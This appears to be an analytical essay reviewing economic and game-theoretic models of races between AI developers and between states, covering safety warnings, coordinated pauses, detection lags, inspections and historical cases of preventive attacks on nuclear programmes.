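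Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes catastrophe more likely in a market above the same critical size, but less likely in a smaller one, because firms that value what they are building spend some of the extra money on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire where only a few firms compete, and Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It also helps if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

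Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger, and even two models with an author in common reach different conclusions. The earlier paper, *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), finds that danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but that additional ones make the players less reckless. In its model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and all the others match that player's level. The effect of adding a competitor evidently depends on how a model represents the contest, so neither paper settles whether a merger of leading AI companies would make people safer.

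Models of AI races now routinely find that developers underinvest in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the mechanism as familiar and estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from the contest itself, from impatience, and from harm that a developer imposes on others. The size of the effect matters more for policy than its existence, but such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about a takeoff that nobody has yet observed.

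### Warnings that speed up a rival

In all these models, a developer's capability is either known or unknown. In practice, developers decide what to reveal, and a safety warning can reveal more than its sender intends. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Ding (2026) modelled this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In Ding's model, a developer finds verifiable evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can repair vulnerable software or tighten access. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning also learns that the sender may have pulled ahead.

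The rival must decide whether to bring forward its next push, such as a training run. Confirmation of the danger is a reason to hold back, but the possibility that the sender is advanced is a reason to hurry, as long as the rival can still catch up. In Ding's model, q is the share of developers with such evidence that are advanced, and the rival is willing to speed up if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least u.

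A developer that warns its rival about a hazard gains b, which includes the benefit of fewer accidents, and loses an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer also loses K_H, and a less advanced one loses a smaller amount, K_L. Advanced developers therefore stay silent more often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that the developer is advanced than it would the discovery of the hazard alone.

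Write x for the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. If q is no greater than u, x is 0. If q is greater than u,

x = b/b†, or 1 if that is smaller, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

If q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1.4 and C = 4, then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8 and x = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced developer expects to lose 0.5 × 2 = 1 from this, so it warns only if its cost is below 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced developer expects to lose 0.5 and warns if its cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5% of the time.

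Advanced developers make up 60% of those that find a hazard, but they report it only 10% of the time, while the others report it 22.5% of the time. Advanced developers therefore report 6% of all hazards and the others report 9%, so 40% of warnings come from advanced developers. This share equals u, which makes the rival indifferent between speeding up and waiting. If the rival always sped up, so few advanced developers would send warnings that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. If it never did, advanced developers would send 60% of the warnings and the rival would want to speed up. In total, developers report 15% of hazards, compared with the 35% they would report if the rival ignored their warnings.

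A law that made developers publish every such finding would stop them from choosing which ones to disclose. Defenders would learn of all the hazards, but the rival would speed up after each disclosure because it would put the chance that the sender is advanced at 60%, well above its threshold of 40%.

### Subsidies and confidential channels

Governments could instead reward developers that warn voluntarily. If a subsidy raises b by a quarter in this example, to 1.75, the number of warnings rises by a quarter. But the rival now speeds up after 62.5% of them, so it speeds up 56% more often overall. An official who checked only the published warnings would miss this, because 40% of senders would still be advanced and each warning would still be accurate.

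Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the sender's only reward is fewer accidents. Such a sender would not accept the costs of warning unless the protection outweighed the added danger from a faster rival. Subsidies and publicity weaken this guarantee, so a company that gains customers or prestige from a warning could leave the world less safe by issuing it. In Ding's numerical example, which is illustrative and not an estimate for any real industry, unsubsidised warnings cut the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points, and the best subsidy increased the reduction to 0.039 points. A larger subsidy brought the reduction back down to 0.024 points, and a very large one raised the chance of an accident by 0.077 points.

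A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model. In the first example, a public warning is worth 1.4 to the sender. Suppose that a confidential report is worth 1.2 because it reaches slightly fewer defenders. In the equilibrium where some public warnings continue, the rival speeds up after 10% of them instead of 50%. Advanced developers report 30% of hazards, about half of those confidentially, and other developers report 32.5%, all publicly. The channel also protects developers that do not use it, because if the rival responded more aggressively to public warnings, advanced developers would switch to confidential reports.

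The result holds only if the channel does not leak to competitors and is nearly as useful to the sender as a public warning. If confidential reports led to far fewer repairs or brought much smaller rewards, developers would ignore the channel and the rival would behave as before.

All of this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it could not, news of the lead would make further investment less attractive to it, so developers with large leads would want to advertise them to discourage competitors. Research on patent races supports only a limited version of this idea. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. The present gap between Anthropic and OpenAI looks easy to close, so Ding's main case seems closer to their situation. A developer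 in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have a lead that its rivals cannot close.

### Moves missing from the models

Rivals in these models can compete harder or take more care, and in some versions they can share technology or stay out, but they cannot bomb a data centre, sabotage a training run or cut off a supply of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state may attack a rival to prevent a shift in power, but set that danger aside to study accidents. The omission matters most when the leader is far ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wide gap is the safest outcome because the second team stops trying to win. But a wide gap might give a government its strongest reason to attack if it could not win the race but could still destroy the leader's facilities.

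The models also leave out theft and embargoes, although the first model gives some idea of their effects if they only change the size of the lead. If enmity is 1 and the second team steals enough of the leader's work to shrink a lead of 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. An embargo on the second team should lower the chance of disaster by widening the lead, but it could also make that team more hostile. If it widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%. The effect of an embargo would therefore depend on how much it raised enmity, which these models treat as fixed.

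Most of these models also leave out time. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose once and learn nothing after the start. In Ding's model, the rival responds to one warning and the game ends. None of the three can therefore distinguish a rival that learns of a lead in two days from one that learns in four months. *To regulate or not* (2019) does include the number of steps left before the goal, and unsafe developers move through them faster than safe ones. But in that model the danger falls only on the developers that take the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

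In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams with "full information" know one another's capabilities but cannot see each other's safety precautions, which they have to infer. Games with continuous monitoring allow a developer that sees its rival cutting corners on safety to threaten to do the same, or to promise to stop if the rival does.

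## Models of rivals who watch each other and can stop

A developer that can see whether its rival is still advancing can stop on condition that the rival stops too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with that preference might still fail to stop. Whether they stop depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other is doing and whether it expects the other to respond.

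### A threshold at which both firms stop

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no more risk of disaster, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

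A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing all of them. Continuing therefore pays as long as the proportional gain in profit is greater than the disaster rate. Suppose that a firm at level x, with a rival at level y, earns

profit = (1 + x)² / (1 + y)

Progress then raises the firm's profit at a proportional rate of 2/(1 + x), wherever the rival stands. With a constant disaster rate of 0.2, the firm wants to stop when

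2/(1 + x) = 0.2, so x = 9

At level 4 the gain is 0.4, twice the disaster rate. By level 12 the gain has fallen to 0.15, and further progress is no longer worth the risk.

If each firm sees the other's decision instantly, both stop at 9. Suppose both have reached that level and firm A stops. Firm B is then the only one still creating danger, and more progress would not be worth the risk, so B stops too. A can foresee this response. If A kept going instead, its best outcome would be for B to stop, and even then A's extra profit would not justify the risk.

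Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond this threshold or ends before the point at which a monopolist would stop. In this example a monopolist would also stop at 9, so every equilibrium ends at exactly 9.

A definite threshold can still be very dangerous. A disaster rate of 0.2 per unit of progress gives an 83% chance of disaster by level 9. Both firms would do better by stopping together at level 4, where the chance is 55%. When they advance side by side, each firm's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so at level x their profits grow at a rate of only 1/(1 + x). At level 4 that rate has fallen to 0.2, the same as the disaster rate. But neither firm can get this result by stopping alone, because the other would continue to level 9. The firm that stopped would then earn 2.5 to its rival's 20, after surviving the same danger.

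### When news of a stop arrives late

A detection lag weakens the incentive to stop first. In the example above, the gains from progress fade so much that the firms would not race forever even with a long lag. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use a case where the gains never fade. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Because the disaster rate is higher than the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, firms that see each other without a lag stop at the start.

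Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first has a bad wait. Its own technology stands still, its rival's progress eats into its profit, and the danger continues because the rival is still racing. If current profit is 1 per unit of time, a stop by both firms is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never finds out is worth 0.74. The value of stopping first lies between 0.74 and 10, and it rises as news gets faster. It matches the value of racing forever when

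average lag = (disaster rate − own gain + rival's harm) / (discount rate × own gain) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15

When firms take longer to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race until it learns that its rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping, and disaster is certain. Firms could still stop together in other equilibria, so a longer lag does not make disaster inevitable.

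If the rates are yearly, the critical lag in this example is 15 years. Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by two to four months, so news would have to be delayed far longer than it is now to reach the critical lag. But the margin depends on how patient the firms are. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a disaster rate just above 0.5, the critical lag would be about one year.

Even when news is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second, because it can keep gaining ground until it hears that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh call this a war of attrition in an August revision of the paper. With the numbers above and fast news, the reward for stopping second is roughly 7.5 times the lag, while each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time that both keep racing. A firm that held out for more than about one lag would lose more than it could gain, so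 the expected overshoot beyond the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. The proof requires that a rival's progress keep doing steady harm, so it does not cover the first example, in which that harm fades.

### Rivals who may never stop

All this assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, meaning the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it is not.

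Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together at a known time, each without waiting for proof that the other has done so. Or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. In most of the cases they study, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, which creates three zones:

- **Low trust.** Neither way works. Every equilibrium is an endless race, and disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational.
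- **Medium trust.** Two rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile, which makes an endless race unlikely. If the odds are twice the level needed to enter this zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most a quarter.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together less risky. A firm can keep racing past the agreed day and stop only once it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting exposes the firm to danger until the proof arrives, and faster detection can shorten that from years to months. If both firms therefore decide to wait, neither ever stops.

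Suppose the rates above are yearly and the odds of rationality are 0.09, so each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average lag is longer than about 28 months, the firms can still stop together. If it is between just under seven months and 28 months, they cannot, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. Monitoring that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, while monitoring that cut it to three months would help.

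The trap looks narrow in this example, since it disappears once each firm thinks its rival is more than about 12% likely to be rational. The threshold is low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of one justifies some risk. It would be higher if a joint stop were worth less relative to racing.

### Firms that can slow down and restart

Real developers can resume after a pause, which undermines the argument for a fixed threshold. A firm that stops at level 9 might start again next month, and its rival knows this. Threats to resume could prolong a race past the threshold or support an earlier stop.

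*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that watch each other and can stop. Each firm can freely change its speed, between 0 and 1, at any moment. Safety, meaning what researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the safety level. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a common risk of disaster until safety catches up, even if they pause.

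Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. Suppose both firms stand exactly at the safety level. If both pace, moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a disaster rate of λ, which for simplicity stays constant. Racing forever is worth

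1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when the first denominator is no larger than the second. The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The left side of the condition is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth that both firms give up. If the danger grows as capability rises further above safety, the same condition holds with λ replaced by the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

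A second cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival determined to race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, the rival keeps advancing at the same speed, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth without easing the competition. It still slows down if the disaster rate is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in this example.

Universal racing is an equilibrium only below 0.25 and permanent pacing only above 0.1, so both are equilibria between the two cutoffs. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Between the cutoffs, firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, and this threat works under the same condition as before.

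Expectations matter most in the middle region. With a disaster rate of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 and racing 4, so both firms prefer to pace. But if each expects the other to race, both race. Faster safety research would help prevent this. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a disaster rate of 0.15 would rule out universal racing.

Starting late makes restraint harder. If the firms are already above the safety level, they have to pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. With the same numbers and yearly rates, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would wait up to about a year. If safety took longer to catch up, they would keep racing indefinitely, even though they would have been willing to pace themselves from the start.

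### Hidden models and the temptation to race

With a deployment lag of L, a firm that promised to pace can secretly race for that long before its rival sees any sign of it, building a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival responds by racing too, both firms move at full speed, so the lead stays the same.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with a discount rate of 0.3 and yearly rates.

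| Disaster rate above the safety level | Equilibria without a lag | Longest deployment lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing only | None |
| 0.11 | Racing and pacing | 4 months |
| 0.15 | Racing and pacing | 22 months |
| 0.20 | Racing and pacing | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | Pacing only | Any |

A lag of two to four months would do little harm to an agreement between firms that believe the danger is well above the cutoff, but it could break an agreement between firms that see pacing as only slightly better than racing. With any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, even at a disaster rate of 0.30.

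Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators such as METR who work inside the company. In their model, this commitment always makes pacing easier. Faster news never destroys an agreement, because the firms trust each other to be rational.

The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. Anthropic and OpenAI already use unreleased systems to speed up their own research, so a secret lead can grow by itself, and an accident could happen before any rival knows the system exists.

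### Moratoriums between states

Governments care about more than profit and may fear losing to a rival more than companies do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Pausing is completely safe, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. A safe win is assigned a value of 1.

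The choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the states, Δ
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, C, measured against the value of a safe win
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, σ, which makes a capability gap matter less

For two equally capable states, the thresholds in the paper's appendix give these results.

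| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two values, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem of trust in their middle region.

The result can differ when one state is visibly ahead. With a lead of 0.2 in the first case, a state would win about 88% of the time when both make the same choice. For values of C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and fears an accident more. The laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

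The first threshold in the table, a C of 1.6, is surprisingly low. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe defeat is worth 0, so this threshold means that losing control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. Anyone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction would probably put C well above that. The 15% risk from racing is harder to defend. It is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, while median forecasts of extinction itself were often around 5%. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

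Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the new national safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government fears an accident more than defeat. President Trump also revoked the order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if they changed their minds.

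Tan (2025) makes an opposing argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the winner takes everything. A player that deploys first might cause a disaster that ruins both sides, but if it waits, its rival will deploy and might cause the same disaster. The risk is the same either way, so it gives neither player a reason to wait, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan concludes that near-disasters will not slow such a race either, since the prize is still there, and proposes making developers liable for harm or requiring them to share the prize.

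*Racing to Ruin* and Tan's model disagree about whether a rival will stop when it sees the other side stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rational rival soon does, so stopping ends the danger. Tan's model has the rival continue, which means that stopping only lets it win. Governments that believe each other's AI programmes are unstoppable will act as Tan predicts, even if both governments are wrong.

### Watching for secret advances during a pause

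Even if both states want a pause, each has to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

If the follower secretly resumed on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because it learns mostly from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. Because the stock of computing power doubles every six months, a secret programme that began after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The time to react therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

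Inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to detect it. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both sides keep and 1 from an open race, while a country that advances unanswered gets 3.2. If timely detection turns an advance into an open race, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the time to react shrinks, however, countries have to pay for more inspections to keep the chance at 32%. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what they gain from the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

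Rivals have less time when their computing power is closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. The countries could not agree to any pause at the original cost of inspections.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented for illustration. The example also works only if even a temporary lead is valuable. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

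### More players, other disasters and sabotage

All these models have two players, but AI development has more. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold still holds with more firms if they observe each other instantly, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop in turn. Other forms of restraint work less well with more players. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of computing power for research. If one adopts the share that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only partway, so a pledge by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automated programming to AI that surpasses all human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

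The same model suggests a stronger kind of visibility, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

The disaster in these models harms every player. Firms count it only as lost profit, and they would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else. But some dangers are less evenly shared. A government may worry most that the leading rival will use a powerful model against it, and stopping its own programme would not remove that danger.

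*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends once both firms stop. If the risk persisted, the firms would care only about how fast it was growing. With a constant disaster rate of 0.2, as in the first example, further progress would add no risk, so the firms would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a higher level of permanent risk can even prolong a race, because the firms have less to lose.

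Like the one-shot models, these models do not include sabotage. If a player could disable the data centres of a rival that would never stop, the result in the low-trust zone might be an attack instead of an endless race. The threat of sabotage might also discourage a secret advance, or it might push developers to hide their work, which would lengthen the detection lag.

### Leaders who doubt the danger

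Fudenberg and Koh's results all depend on the disaster rate the players believe in, but the actual rate determines what happens to them. In the first example, if both firms think the rate is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, they stop at level 19 instead of 9, and the chance of disaster rises from 83% to 98%. In the pacing example, if both firms think the rate is 0.08 when it is really 0.15, they race, although they would do better by pacing.

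When two firms disagree about the risk, the one that worries less decides how far both go. Suppose the true rate is 0.2, as firm A believes, but firm B believes it is 0.1, and each knows what the other thinks. If A stopped at 9, B would carry on to 19 and the danger would continue, so A gains nothing by stopping early and keeps up with B. Seeing each other's progress does not help, because the firms disagree about the risk, not about each other's position. Evidence of danger that both accept, such as test results, would help more.

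Greater fear does not always make a pause easier, though. Gan compares two levels of danger by replacing the assumed risks in the pause game with simulated ones. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from a pause that, at the original cost of inspections, they would keep it for only about three days. If the risk is 75%, they value the pause highly, but a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible. The agreement then holds for roughly four months before inspections become too expensive.

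## Preventive attack and arms control in the nuclear record

Since 1945, governments that saw a rival approaching the atomic bomb have offered treaties, bombed reactors, or watched the rival succeed. Their choices are the closest real-world evidence of how states respond to a visible lead in a dangerous technology, and they include moves that the models of AI races leave out. The most drastic is preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

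### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. A state whose power is growing can promise not to demand more later, but once it is stronger it will want to, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

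A preventive war can start even if neither side misjudges the other or wants conquest. The declining state need not expect an invasion, because it attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made them more willing to risk one.

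*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the danger of preventive attack is greatest when power shifts by a large amount in a short time. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. The declining state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.3 from the next period on. The winner takes everything permanently, and war lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.1 in every period, whoever wins. The rival proposes each division and never offers more than it must to prevent an attack. Let δ be the weight the declining state puts on the next period relative to this one.

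If it attacks now, it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period, which is worth

0.5 / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most that the rival can give it in this period is everything, or 1. After that, a war would bring the declining state only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period, so the rival offers 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.2δ / (1 − δ)

Attacking is worth more when

0.5 > (1 − δ) + 0.2δ, or equivalently δ > 0.625

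Below this threshold, one generous period makes up for all the lean ones that follow. Above it, the rival would have to promise more than 0.2 in later periods, and it would not keep that promise.

This example assumes that the rival concedes as little as it can. If fighting also reduced the rival's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the rival conceded everything it could credibly promise, the declining state would get 0.4 per period after the shift. The threshold would then rise to about 0.83, so larger concessions would reduce the danger of preventive attack but not remove it.

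A period here is the time before the new balance of power takes hold. If a state values next year at 90% of this year, its discount factor δ is 0.9 for a shift that takes a year and about 0.996 for one that takes two weeks. Holding everything for two weeks does little to make up for decades with a share of 0.2. If the state discounts at the same rate, δ would fall to 0.625 only if the period lasted about four and a half years.

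With these numbers, the declining state attacks even if the shift takes a year, so a faster shift makes no difference. Speed would matter if the state lost more by fighting. With a loss of 0.55 per period, the threshold would be 0.95, and the state would tolerate a shift over a year but attack to prevent one over two weeks. With a loss of 0.6 or more, it would never gain by attacking, however fast the shift. A war between nuclear powers could easily cause losses that large, which is the best reason to doubt that the theory predicts an American or Chinese attack over AI.

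Fearon argues that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals gain a matching amount. The home government of a leading AI developer could in principle do the same by sharing models or computing power, but only if the transfer were large enough to restore the balance of power and hard to take back.

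### Hidden programmes and revealing inspections

In this example, the shift in power is bound to happen. That fits economic growth, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If a rival would see such an investment at once, it can deter it by threatening war, and neither the investment nor the war happens. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished. Knowing this, its rival may strike without conclusive evidence and hit a state that is not arming.

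AI programmes fall between these two cases, since rivals can see a new data centre but not a better training method. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on rivals being able to see those bids. An intelligence explosion might also resemble economic growth once it had begun, since a threat made after that point would come too late to deter the decision to start it.

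Uncertainty can sometimes make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that earlier models predict too many wars because they ignore this. A government has a reason to wait if it is unsure how much a rival will gain, but a reason to strike if it suspects a secret programme. Rivals in AI face both kinds of uncertainty at once, and the theory cannot determine which will matter more.

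*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections, which ought to remove the suspicion. In the paper's model, an agreement works only if inspectors see enough to detect cheating in time but don't learn so much that the other side would gain by attacking or by building up its own forces. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival needs a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any inspections that gave it more than a 40% chance would also reveal enough targets to make an attack attractive. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides.

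In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the other side was arming. This would hold however strong the temptation to cheat, and detection would not have to be certain. On this account, the main obstacle to an agreement is the other information inspectors might learn.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not land and air forces, because verifying those limits would have required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. In the third case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would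 use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

### Four decisions about a rival's bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. On a simple reading, the theory predicts an attack on the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, and some Americans argued for one. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. The United States also expected its monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later.

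In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and resisted the inspections. Either order required one side to rely on a promise that the other would later have reason to break. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed, or the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

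In the early 1960s the United States faced the same choice over China. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how President Kennedy seriously considered force. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials also sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success. They decided against an attack partly because of the military drawbacks. Some government analysts had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The theory fits this case reasonably well, since the expected shift in power was modest and the military drawbacks of a war were large.

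Israel reached the opposite decision over Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it bombed in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraqi nuclear bombs would threaten Israel's existence, and the programme depended on one building that a single air raid could destroy. Iran had already bombed the site in September 1980 but caused only minor damage. Israel's raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

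It is harder to establish how much the raid delayed Iraq's programme, because nobody can know how fast it would have progressed with the reactor intact. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Iraq's later history is consistent with that warning. By the 1991 Gulf War it had come very close to a bomb, and according to Coe and Vaynman it had hidden the extent of its progress from the United States.

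Iran had many more facilities than Iraq, and for years this helped to protect it. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked anyway, and nine days later the United States struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a complex near Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Iranian officials accused the agency of having helped the attackers. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this fear, whether or not the accusation was true. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war with Iran. The two governments had judged force necessary again at most eight months after the first strikes, which had also left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

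### How often states attack

Four famous cases could mislead, because cases in which a government stayed silent about a rival's programme don't become famous. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) provides the most systematic evidence. It compiles every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and tests statistically which conditions made this more likely.

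Countries were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme when the two had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. The result for past fighting is statistically solid, and other researchers obtained the same coefficient, 2.845, when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. Their rerun confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about which plans counted as serious.

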